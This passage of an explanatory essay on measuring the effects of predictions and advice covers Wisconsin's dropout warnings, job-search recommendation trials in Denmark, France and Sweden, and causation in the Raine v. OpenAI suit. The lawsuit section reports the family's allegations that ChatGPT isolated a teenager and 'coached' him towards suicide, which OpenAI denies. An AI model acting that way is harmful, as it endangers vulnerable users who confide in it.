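However, the scores were badly calibrated. Pupils at every score level graduated more often than predicted, and the gaps were far too large to be mainly the result of warnings that helped pupils graduate. Among White pupils with a score of about 0.35, about 80% graduated. Non-White pupils who graduated at the same rate had scores of about 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached them later than White pupils with the same risk.

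The fall in the AUC from an early estimate of 0.86 is equally ambiguous. Successful help for high-risk pupils would lower the AUC, but by a rough calculation, a gain of 5 percentage points in their graduation rate would account for only about 0.02 of the fall. The training data also included year groups that the system had already scored. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016, and the system had produced scores for at least three of those five year groups.

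### Comparing pupils on either side of a line

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to find out whether the labels helped anyone. This method applies when a rule assigns people to different treatments depending on whether they score above or below a cut-off.

DEWS labelled pupils high-risk (red) if their predicted chance of graduating was below 0.785 even after adding a margin of about 0.03, and low-risk if it was above 0.785 even after subtracting that margin. It labelled the rest moderate (yellow). A pupil with a predicted chance of 0.754 therefore received a red label, and one with 0.756 received a yellow one. These pupils hardly differ, so if red labels bring help that works, pupils just below the cutoff should graduate at a higher rate than those just above it.

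Simply comparing the groups on each side would be slightly unfair, because pupils with lower scores graduate less often anyway. Suppose that graduation rises by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 of score, and that red labels add 5 points. Pupils within 0.01 below the line would then graduate only 4 points more often than pupils within 0.01 above it. To correct for this, analysts fit a separate straight line on each side and measure the gap where the two lines meet the cut-off:

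*Y* = α + τ*H* + β*H*(*u* − 0.785) + γ(*u* − 0.785)

*Y* is 1 for pupils who graduated on time and 0 for others, *u* is the upper figure, and *H* is 1 for pupils with a high-risk label. τ is the jump, and the other terms let the lines have different slopes. The method assumes that if all pupils had the same label, average graduation rates would change smoothly across the cut-off. That would be false if teachers could move a pupil's score over the line or if another programme used the same cut-off. Teachers were unlikely to be able to do this in Wisconsin, because the state computed the scores from many pieces of information.

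| Change of label | Estimated change in graduation | 95% interval | Pupils used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

The red label may have helped a lot, had no effect, or done slight harm. Perdomo and colleagues note that a 75% interval for the red label excludes zero, but if labels had no effect, one in four such intervals would exclude zero by chance. They also compare an effect of 4.8 points to the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. An effect that large would be surprising for a coloured label, which is a reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller.

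The estimate is imprecise because the method uses fewer than 1% of the 215,000 pupils, those close to the line between moderate and high risk. Estimating a gap at the edge of the data also roughly doubles the margin of error, so these 1,888 pupils provide about as much information as 470 would in a randomised trial. A trial would need about 770 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 83% to 88%. About 6% of Wisconsin's 65,000 pupils per grade, or 3,900 a year, received a moderate label. The state could have run a large enough trial with a single year's pupils by giving a random half of these 3,900 a red label instead, though the results would still have taken four years or more.

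### Where the comparison stops

A regression discontinuity estimates the effect only at the cut-off. Most pupils with a red label had scores well below 0.755, and they may have gained more from help than pupils near the cut-off, or school counsellors may have been unable to help them. Pupils with a red label made up only 11% of all pupils, so even if the chance of graduating rose by 4.8 points for all of them, the state's graduation rate would rise by about half a point, which would be hard to notice in the yearly figures.

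The jump also measures the effect of the label rather than of the whole system. A counsellor who ignored the colours and worked through the scores in order would treat pupils at 0.754 and 0.756 alike, so the jump would be zero even if the scores had led to excellent help for both. If counsellors had limited time and moved it from yellow pupils to red ones, a form of interference, the jump would include the yellow pupils' loss as well as the red pupils' gain.

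The estimate also doesn't show what helped, if anything did. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that Wisconsin didn't tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically record what they did. About two thirds of districts logged in each year. Perdomo and colleagues analyzed only districts that logged in every year, so disuse of the website can't explain the uncertain result, but logging in doesn't mean that a school tutored any pupils.

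Randomised trials of other early-warning systems are not limited to pupils near a cut-off, but they have been short. One covered 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils and followed them for a year. According to Perdomo and colleagues, it found slightly less chronic absence and no effect on other outcomes such as suspensions or low grades, though *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says the system also reduced course failure. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Better attendance may eventually raise graduation rates, but neither trial lasted long enough to test this.

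### What the schools already revealed

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. They then compared the 11% of pupils with the lowest predicted chance of graduating under each model. Of the pupils chosen with individual information, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those chosen by school and district alone.

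They argue that this difference hardly matters. If an intervention raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone whose chance is not already close to 100%, giving it to either group would produce the same number of additional graduates. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts were just as reliable in Wisconsin and "much more actionable". A state can give a school smaller classes or better buildings, which it can't do for one pupil. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts.

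The argument assumes that help raises every pupil's chance of graduating on time by the same number of percentage points. Suppose instead that help prevents one in eight dropouts. Among 100 pupils chosen by individual prediction, 39 would fail to graduate on time without help, and help would prevent about 4.9 of those failures. Among 100 chosen according to their school, 32 would fail and help would prevent 4. Individual predictions would then produce about a fifth more graduates from the same effort. The opposite is also possible, because the pupils chosen according to their school had better attendance and test scores and may have needed less help to graduate. The DEWS data do not show who benefits from help, so they cannot settle the question.

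School-level targeting would also miss struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of pupils in the test data were outside the group that school-level targeting would select, even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these pupils are in better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them. They argue that in Wisconsin, finding help that reliably changes whether pupils graduate is harder than finding the pupils who need it.

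## Job-search advice in Denmark: what happens when many people follow the same advice

A dropout warning is meant to change what happens to the pupil it names. Advice about where to look for work can also change what happens to other people, because an applicant who gets a job takes it from someone else who wanted it. This is interference, which the simple analysis of a randomised trial assumes does not happen. (Interference can also be helpful, as when treating some children for worms protects others in nearby schools.)

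*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 92,098 unemployed people in Denmark. The share who got online advice varied from place to place. Two kinds of advice raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over a year in places where fewer than half of job seekers got advice. In places where more than three quarters got it, recipients did no better than job seekers without it.

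### A successful trial that adds no jobs

Suppose a town has 1,000 job seekers, and its employers will fill 210 jobs this year, whoever applies. Advice makes a job seeker one and a half times as likely to be hired as someone without it.

| People with advice | How many of them find work | How many others find work | Posts filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 210 |
| 100 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 210 |
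| 500 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 84 of 500 (16.8%) | 210 |
| 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | – | 210 |

A researcher who gives the advice to a random 100 of a town's 1,000 job seekers will find that it raises the chance of work by 10 percentage points. But 21% of job seekers would have found work if nobody had the advice. Compared with that, the 100 advised people gained 9 points, or nine jobs, and the other 900 lost 1 point, which is also nine jobs. Giving the advice to everyone would add no jobs either. Running the same trial in a hundred similar towns would make the 10-point estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show that the advice adds no jobs overall, because every control group would have lost jobs to advised people.

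Three effects are involved. Let *Y*(1, *s*) be the average outcome of people who get advice when a share *s* of local job seekers gets it, and let *Y*(0, *s*) be the average outcome of people in the same place who don't.

direct effect at share *s* = *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*)

spillover effect on people without advice = *Y*(0, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0)

total effect of giving it to everyone = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)

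In the town, the direct effect is 10 points when 10% of people have the advice, the spillover is −1 point, and the total effect is zero. Spillovers can also hurt people who have the advice, since their chance of finding work falls from 30% to 21% as the advice spreads. An ordinary trial estimates only the direct effect, and only at the share of people who had the advice during the trial.

Real employers do not have a fixed number of posts. If advice sends a good applicant to a firm that would otherwise have left a post empty, one more person has a job. Economists use the term "equilibrium effect" for the effect that remains after applicants and employers have adjusted to one another. It could be a loss, zero, or any gain up to the full amount that a small trial suggests.

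### The dashboard and the two-stage design

Danes who receive unemployment benefits must log in to the employment service's website at least once a week. They must also list the occupations in which they are looking for work. Altmann and colleagues used a new panel on each person's main page to show two kinds of advice. One was the number of current vacancies in the person's listed occupations within 50 km. The other was a recommendation of up to three further occupations, chosen from the ones that unemployed people with the same background had most often moved into between 2013 and 2016. Some job seekers saw the vacancy count, some saw the recommendations, some saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the website.

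The researchers randomised in two stages, first assigning each of Denmark's 98 municipalities a share of job seekers to receive advice (0% in 10 municipalities, 60% in 44 and 90% in 44), then randomly choosing who would receive it within each municipality. Comparing people with and without advice in areas with the same share gives the direct effect at that share. Comparing people without advice across areas with different shares gives the spillover. Because people also look for work across municipal borders, the researchers defined the local share as the share in a person's own municipality and the bordering ones. It ranged from 10% to 91%.

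Government registers supplied everyone's hours and earnings for the following 12 months, so nobody had to answer a survey. The period ended just before Denmark's first Covid-19 lockdown.

### Gains that shrink as the advice spreads

The table shows earnings over the year relative to those of people without advice in areas where the local share was low. Each percentage is a published estimate divided by average earnings of about 146,000 kroner.

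| Local share with advice | No advice | Recommendations | Vacancy count | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 (baseline) | +8.7% | +8.5% | +7.8% |
| 50% to 75% | +2.3% | +3.1% | +4.3% | +2.3% |
| Over 75% | +2.0% | +0.7% | +1.5% | +1.5% |

The direct effect is the difference between two figures in the same row. For recommendations, it falls from 8.7% in the first row to 0.8% in the second and −1.4% in the third, and the last two are not statistically different from zero. The fall was mostly because people with recommendations earned less where more people had advice, a spillover of about −8% between the first row and the last. Showing both kinds of advice did not help more than showing one, perhaps because recommendations led people to search more widely and vacancy counts led them to search more narrowly.

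The bottom row also gives a rough estimate of the total effect, a gain of about 1% for people with advice. The advice may have helped them even though they did no better than the control group, because the control group in those areas may have gained as well. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a small gain from none. It also leaves out people who could have lost out on jobs to those with advice, such as people who became unemployed after the researchers drew their sample on 17 March 2019 and people looking for a new job while employed.

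Altmann and colleagues found much smaller effects when they ignored the local shares and compared everyone with advice to everyone without it. After a year, the vacancy count had raised earnings by 1.9%, and neither the recommendations nor the combination of the two had a significant effect. An official who saw only these figures might have abandoned the recommendations, although they seem to have worked well for people whose neighbours mostly didn't get them. The simple Danish comparison therefore understated how well advice would work if only a few people got it, whereas the trial in the invented town overstated how well it would work if everyone did.

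There is reason for some caution about the 8.7%. Ten municipalities gave no advice, and the rest advised more than 59% of their job seekers, so advised people could have a local share below 50% only if they lived beside one of those ten. The largest gains therefore depend on advised people in a few places, and many of the people they were compared with probably lived across the municipal border. Altmann and colleagues tested for existing differences by looking at people who were unemployed a year earlier, before the experiment. Their earnings did not differ significantly between areas that later had low and high shares, but they were about 3% lower in the high-share areas, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. A 3% difference could account for some of the 8-point fall, but not most of it.

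The gain is also large for such a small change in behaviour. People without advice sent 26.5% of their registered applications to occupations that the system would have recommended. Seeing the recommendations raised that share by 0.6 percentage points. These figures cover all areas and only the first four weeks, and people may not have registered every application. Still, it is hard to see how such a small shift could raise a year's earnings by nearly 9%. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, the same researchers' public summary for IZA World of Labor, puts the gain at "more than 5%" without explaining the lower figure.

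### Did advised people compete with each other?

Altmann and colleagues think that advised people competed with each other for the same jobs. People who list the same occupations receive the same advice, so they may all apply for the same vacancies. To test this, the researchers divided the number of applications in each occupation by the number of vacancies. In low-share areas, people with recommendations applied to occupations with about a third fewer applications per vacancy than the control group did. In high-share areas, they applied to occupations with about 13% more.

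This fits the explanation, but most of the reversal came from the control group, whose occupations became about a third less crowded as the advice spread. For people with recommendations, competition rose by only about 13% between low-share and high-share areas, which was not statistically significant. The pattern also largely disappeared when the researchers counted applications over the whole year. Crowding among advised people is still the most natural explanation for their lower earnings, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that earnings fell.

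People without advice lost out in the invented town, but in Denmark they seem to have gained slightly, if anything. The difference may depend on whether advice makes people better at competing for the same jobs or sends them to different ones. Earlier studies of traditional job-search assistance often found losses among people outside the programme. Altmann and colleagues cite several, including Gautier and others (2018) on an earlier Danish programme. Such losses can make a programme look worthwhile in a trial even if it would do harm at scale, because the measured gain to participants includes the outsiders' losses.

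Route-guidance apps raise the same problem as advice that sends people elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 drivers use a main road every morning, and the trip takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every 50 cars on the road. An app sends some of them to a side road, where the trip takes 15 minutes plus 1 minute for every 20 cars.

| Drivers sent to the side road | Minutes by side road | Minutes by main road | Average |
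|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 20 | 28 | 27.2 |
| 300 | 30 | 24 | 25.8 |
| 500 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

The first 100 drivers diverted save 10 minutes each. Once the app diverts 300, they save nothing and arrive later than the drivers who stayed on the main road, but the average journey is shorter than before because the main road has less traffic. At 500, the app's users are much worse off and the average journey is back to 30 minutes. Comparing users with non-users would give the wrong answer at every stage. With 300 diverted, for example, the app would appear to add 6 minutes to a journey, when it saves an average of 4.2 minutes across all drivers.

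### Personalised recommendations in France and Sweden

The Danish system recommended occupations, and many people received the same ones. Two larger experiments recommended particular employers or vacancies, and these recommendations differed much more from person to person. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) emailed about 530,000 French job seekers, naming up to eight firms that were likely to hire. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) added a list of suggestions generated by machine learning to Sweden's largest job board.

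| | What the researchers randomised | Result for people with advice | Evidence of crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Share with advice in each municipality, then job seekers | Earnings up 8% to 9% at low shares, no clear gain over others at high shares | Strong for earnings, weaker for applications |
| France | Job seekers, and how often emails named each firm | Short-term hiring up 1% (*p* = 0.09), no clear change overall | Fewer hires per application at firms named more often (*p* = 0.09) |
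| Sweden | Job seekers, vacancies and, later, whole local markets | Employment up 0.7% | Small or not significant |

The French team designed its recommendations to avoid crowding. A computer model set the probability of recommending each firm to each job seeker so as to maximise expected hires in the area. The model assumed that doubling a firm's applicants would less than double its hires, so it did not send everyone to the most promising firms. It also assumed that applicants were less likely to succeed outside their own occupation.

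To measure crowding, Behaghel and colleagues randomly chose some firms to be recommended to about 85 people on average and others to about 41. At the first group of firms, 0.66% of applications led to a job, compared with 0.77% at the second. This 13% drop is probably too large for crowding alone to explain. Few people acted on the emails, so the extra recommendations increased applications by only about 4%. Even if each firm's number of hires were fixed, that increase would lower the success rate by only about 4%. The rest of the drop may be due to chance, or the extra recommendations may have gone to less suitable people.

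The researchers also left 310 of France's 404 commuting zones out of the experiment, which let them look for losses across whole markets. Those estimates were too imprecise to be useful, which is unsurprising given how little the emails affected the people who got them. The trial had no group whose recommendations ignored crowding, so it cannot show that the more careful design worked better than a simple one.

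In Sweden, the system recommended vacancies that others with similar clicks had viewed, so a person's list could easily fill up with popular jobs. To limit this, the researchers removed vacancies with more than 200 clicks in the past month, about 15% of the total. They showed the lists to a random half of users and kept a random half of vacancies off every list. In the last five months, they also paired similar local markets and removed all vacancies in one market of each pair from the lists.

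Registered job seekers who saw the lists were more likely to have earnings afterwards, by 0.4 percentage points on a base of 60.5%, a relative increase of 0.7%. (An undated abstract of the study, *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, gives 0.6%.) Vacancies kept off the lists received slightly fewer clicks and applications in markets with recommendations than in markets without any, but the differences were not statistically significant. This comparison tests whether employers lost applicants, so it doesn't show whether any job seekers lost jobs.

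The closest evidence on job seekers comes from people who never saw the lists. They applied as often to vacancies recommended to other users as to similar vacancies kept off the lists, but they were 1.5% less likely to get jobs with the employers whose vacancies were recommended. Le Barbanchon and colleagues calculate that crowding took only about 0.05 percentage points off the advised group's 2% advantage in getting recommended jobs. But their formula compares people who saw the lists with people who did not, so any loss that both groups shared cancels out. The 1.5% gap is not much smaller than the 2% advantage. Some of the gap may reflect better chances at the vacancies that advised people neglected, in which case the overall loss was smaller than the gap suggests.

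Le Barbanchon and colleagues interpret their results as suggesting that displacement is of limited importance. Personal lists may well cause less crowding than recommending a few occupations, and the Swedish lists had their largest effects on less popular vacancies. But an employment gain of 0.7% could displace very few people, so the losses would be hard to detect in a trial even if every job gained by one person was lost by another.

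### Ways to measure or prevent crowding, and their costs

Randomising whole markets is the most direct way to measure the total effect, since people in an area without advice face little competition from advised people elsewhere. However, the estimates are less precise because there are few areas to compare. The Danish experiment had 92,098 participants but only 98 municipalities, ten of them without advice. It estimated a 2% spillover gain for people without advice in high-share areas, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 1.5% to a gain of about 5.6%. Larger areas would reduce competition across borders, but there would be fewer of them. The experiment also has to take place before a general launch, because no area is left without a chatbot once it is available everywhere.

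Researchers can create more comparisons by switching advice on and off in the same area over time. This works well for traffic, where jams usually clear by the next day, but poorly for job search, because people hired while the advice is on still have their jobs after it goes off, and people remember what they have read. Each period would have to last months, so a trial would have few periods, and seasonal hiring could easily distort the comparison.

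Equilibrium models need no such areas or periods. Economists estimate how people choose where to apply and how employers respond, then calculate what would happen if everyone had the advice. Altmann and colleagues set out a simple version, in which a person's chance of a job offer depends on an occupation's tightness:

θ = *v* ÷ *u*

Here *v* is the number of vacancies and *u* is the total effort that job seekers put into the occupation. If advice doubles *u* and employers add no vacancies, tightness halves, but if vacancies also double, tightness doesn't change and nobody loses. The answer to the most important question therefore depends on what we assume about employers, and a small trial provides little evidence for choosing that assumption.

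A service can also try to prevent crowding by spreading people across jobs, as the French model did, but this may mean giving some people advice that is worse for them. In France, 0.50% of applications to a neighbouring occupation succeeded, compared with 0.75% of applications within a person's own occupation, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). An adviser meant to act for one client would have to decide whether to recommend the second-best job when others have already heard about the best.

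Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice only to the people it helps most. This would keep the overall share of job seekers receiving advice low, but would leave others without it. In low-share areas, recommendations mainly helped people whose listed occupations had few vacancies per job seeker. If these people listed the same occupation, they would receive the same recommendations and could crowd each other out, even if they were a small share of all local job seekers. The researchers acknowledge that a service would first need to know who competes with whom.

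## Lawsuits over chatbot conversations: dividing responsibility for one outcome

The trials of job-search advice estimated average effects on thousands of people, but a court has to decide whether certain advice helped cause one person's injury or death. Nobody can observe what would have happened to that person without the advice. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide claim that his conversations with ChatGPT caused his death. OpenAI denies it. As of October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the question.

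Philosophers and computer scientists call an event an "actual cause" if it helped bring about a particular outcome. An average effect is not enough to identify an actual cause, since a drug that helps most patients may still have killed a particular patient.

### What each side argues

Adam Raine, who lived in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim, among other things, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn of its dangers.

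On causation, the parents argue that ChatGPT changed the course of their son's life over several months. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that it went from homework aid to "confidant and therapist" and isolated him from his family. They also allege that OpenAI could have detected and stopped the dangerous conversations, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material. In testimony to a Senate committee, Raine and Raine (2025) accused ChatGPT of spending months "coaching" their son towards suicide.

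OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the chats, read in full, show that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that Adam had written that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* adds that, according to the company's filing, Adam also wrote that a higher dose of medication had worsened his depression and that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help.

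OpenAI's fallback argument, quoted by Futurism, is that "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", the cause was Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, because the company's terms of service forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the complaint quotes the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The transcripts should be excellent evidence of what Adam and the chatbot wrote, better than a court usually has about a private conversation, but they are much weaker evidence of what he would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

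### Where the case stands

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, brought twelve ChatGPT cases together under one judge and paused them all until the judge took charge. OpenAI and most of the plaintiffs' lawyers supported coordination, but Adam's father opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces those lawyers' motion, with a warning that it is a partisan document. The lawyers counted five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among the first eight cases. They expected both sides to call experts on causation and challenge each other's experts, and noted that no such case about a chatbot had yet gone to trial.

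The latest reported step in the joint proceedings is procedural. On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents several of the families, announced three further suits against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his family's account that he had no history of mental illness, that the police found no conflict at home, and that investigators listed long philosophical exchanges with an AI as a contributing factor. If this account is right, OpenAI will have fewer other possible causes to point to than in the Raine case. But that would not prove what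 would have happened without the chatbot, since families and police can easily miss a teenager's depression.

### But-for causation

Under the usual legal test, a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that conduct. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that this is probably true. As Holland insisted, nobody can answer such a counterfactual question without first naming the alternative. For the claim of defective design, the natural alternative is a ChatGPT that ended such conversations or alerted someone. For the claim about warnings, it is the same ChatGPT with parents who knew the risks. A third alternative is a world in which Adam never used a chatbot, and the answer could differ for each.

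OpenAI points to Adam's years of suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, which make it more likely that he would have died under any of these alternatives. But a person can live with such thoughts for years and then die because of something new. The law also does not excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually vulnerable. The 100 referrals OpenAI cites are evidence that the chatbot often gave appropriate advice, but its other replies could still have done harm.

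Courts that hear cases about drugs and chemicals sometimes use population figures to judge a single injury. If *r*₀ is the risk without exposure and *r*₁ the risk with it, then

probability that the exposure was a but-for cause ≥ (*r*₁ − *r*₀) ÷ *r*₁

Suppose a drug raises the risk of serious bleeding from 2% to 5%. Of every five patients who bleed while taking it, at least three would not have bled otherwise, so the probability that the drug caused any one patient's bleed is at least 60%. This probability exceeds 50% whenever the drug more than doubles the risk. The figure is a minimum because the drug may also prevent some bleeds, in which case it must cause more of the others. A drug that less than doubles the risk may therefore still be the probable cause of a given injury. The calculation requires patients who take the drug to be comparable to those who don't, and it treats each patient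 as a typical member of the group.

Chatbot lawsuits lack such figures. The UK trial of personal advice was far too small to estimate an effect on suicide. A comparison of heavy users with other people would be badly confounded, because distress may lead people to talk to a chatbot for hours. Experts will probably have to argue from the transcripts, Adam's medical history and general research on suicide, and even careful experts could well disagree.

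### Substantial factors

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, the 1991 decision in which the state's Supreme Court endorsed this test for negligence. A 12-year-old had drowned on a lake trip with a friend's family. The jury found the adults negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The court concluded that this phrase confuses jurors, who may take it to mean the cause nearest in time or place.

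Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. Adam's earlier illness and the chatbot's replies could therefore both qualify. In most cases the instruction also includes the but-for test, so conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Suicide raises a further difficulty because courts have often treated it as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant could be liable if the negligence led to a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse to commit it. The court was more willing to allow liability when a defendant had meant to cause serious distress. The Raine case may therefore depend partly on Adam's state of mind in his last weeks, as well as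 on whether he would otherwise have lived.

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. The textbook example is a house that burns down when two separate fires merge. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so neither passes the test and the owner can recover nothing from the people who started them. Courts make an exception to avoid this result. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a railway could be liable for a fire that was a substantial element in the damage, even if another fire would have done the same damage. California judges likewise leave the but-for sentence out of the jury instruction when there are independent causes of this kind.

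The exception gives a sensible answer about the fires, but the phrase "substantial factor" includes no method for reaching that answer. Computer scientists have tried to develop one.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a formal definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The simplest version is in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). This definition starts with a model, which is a list of variables and an equation for each that gives its value from the others.

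Suppose a patient has a serious allergy that nobody has recorded. At noon a nurse follows an AI assistant's advice and gives an antibiotic. A doctor has already ordered the same antibiotic for one o'clock, to be given only if the patient has not yet had it. The patient has an allergic reaction that afternoon. The model has two equations:

second dose = doctor's order and no noon dose

reaction = noon dose or second dose

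An event counts as an actual cause of an outcome if it passes three tests.

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Some set of other facts exists such that, if those facts stay as they actually were and the event is changed, the outcome no longer happens. In symbols, [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*\*] ¬φ, where *X* is the event, *x*′ its changed value, *W* the facts held fixed, *w*\* their actual values and ¬φ the absence of the outcome.
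3. No smaller part of the event would pass the second test by itself. This keeps irrelevant details out of the cause.

| | Noon dose | Doctor's order | Second dose | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remove the noon dose | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the noon dose, hold the second dose at "no" | No | Yes | No | No |
| Remove the doctor's order | Yes | No | No | Yes |

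The second row is the but-for test, which the noon dose fails because the doctor's order would have led to the same reaction without it. The third row shows why the noon dose is still the cause. The patient never received a second dose, and if that fact is held fixed, removing the noon dose prevents the reaction. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes the doctor's order a cause, because the noon dose produces the reaction whatever the doctor ordered.

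If no facts are held fixed, the second test is the same as the but-for test. The Halpern–Pearl definition therefore accepts any single event that passes the but-for test, and also cases in which a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. A company might use the common defence that the user would have received the same harmful advice from another chatbot. That argument can defeat a but-for claim, but it fails under the Halpern–Pearl definition if the other chatbot did not in fact give the advice.

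The two-fire case differs because both fires reached the house. In the medical version, a nurse and a doctor each give a dose at the same moment, and either dose by itself would have caused the reaction. Changing only one dose would not prevent the reaction, whatever else stays fixed, but changing both would. Under the 2015 definition, the two doses together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. The 2005 definition allows some facts to take values they did not actually have, so under it each dose is a cause on its own.

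### Degrees of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern used the 2005 approach to define how responsible each cause is, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count the smallest number of other changes, *k*, that would have to occur before the outcome depended on the cause in question:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

With two simultaneous doses, removing one makes the reaction depend on the other. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and each dose has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. An event that passes the but-for test needs no other change, so its degree is 1.

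Suppose a hospital committee of five approves an unsafe dosing rule, for which it needs three votes.

| Vote | Other votes that must switch before one "yes" is decisive | Responsibility of each "yes" voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The measure matches a common intuition that each person is less responsible when more people take part. But the scores add up to more than 1, so they cannot be used to divide damages. The measure also ignores probability, so a change that was likely counts the same as one that was nearly impossible.

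Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, much as one would separate a bad result from an unreasonable decision. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely each one seemed. If a doctor reasonably puts the chance of an allergy at 2%, gives the antibiotic, and the patient reacts, the doctor is fully responsible for the reaction in this technical sense, but their degree of blame is only 0.02. If the allergy was on the first page of the patient's record, a court would use the probability the doctor should have assigned, which is close to 1.

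### The choice of model and of what is normal

The main objection to these definitions is that the person who builds the model can change the verdict. In the allergy example, suppose the analyst leaves out the second dose and writes only

reaction = noon dose or doctor's order

This equation correctly predicts whether there is a reaction in all four combinations of dose and order. But it makes the doctor's order part of the cause, with a responsibility of 1/2, whereas in the fuller model the order was not a cause. Halpern accepts that causation is relative to a model and argues that this is useful because people can then trace their disagreement to a particular variable or equation. In court, however, the two sides' experts could apply the same definition correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

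Even an agreed model may not settle what caused an outcome. Suppose a surgeon gives a preventive antibiotic, no bacteria enter the wound, and the patient recovers. Recovery requires either the antibiotic or the absence of bacteria, so the equation has the same form as the one for two simultaneous doses. By the 2005 definition, the antibiotic caused the recovery. Few people would agree, since there were no bacteria for it to kill.

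Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed a remedy in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015). They rank possible situations by how normal they are, and disregard a counterfactual that is less normal than what actually happened. Recovery would depend on the antibiotic only if the wound were infected. If a clean wound is the normal case, that counterfactual doesn't count, so the antibiotic is not a cause. "Normal" can mean what is usual or what a rule or moral duty requires.

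Norms matter most when the alleged cause is a failure to act. Adam might have lived if ChatGPT had ended the conversations, but many other things that people and companies did not do might also have saved him. The Raines' comparison with copyright is in effect an argument about norms, because a company that routinely stops one kind of conversation can be expected to stop a more dangerous kind. OpenAI, by citing its terms of service, proposes a different norm, under which Adam's use of the product was the abnormal event. Because no formula can settle which norm applies, legislators, judges and juries have to decide what a chatbot company owes a teenager. Whether the company's failure to act counts as a cause depends on that decision.

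### A Shapley division

When several parties are at fault, a California jury can assign a percentage of the fault to each, including the injured person, but the law provides no formula for doing so. In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, which researchers now use to divide effects among causes.

Suppose a hospital patient receives too much of a blood thinner after an AI system gives wrong advice, nobody checks the doctor's order, and a blood test that would have revealed the problem comes late. The table shows how many percentage points each combination of these three failures adds to the risk of serious bleeding.

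| Failures present | Added risk, in points |
|---|---|
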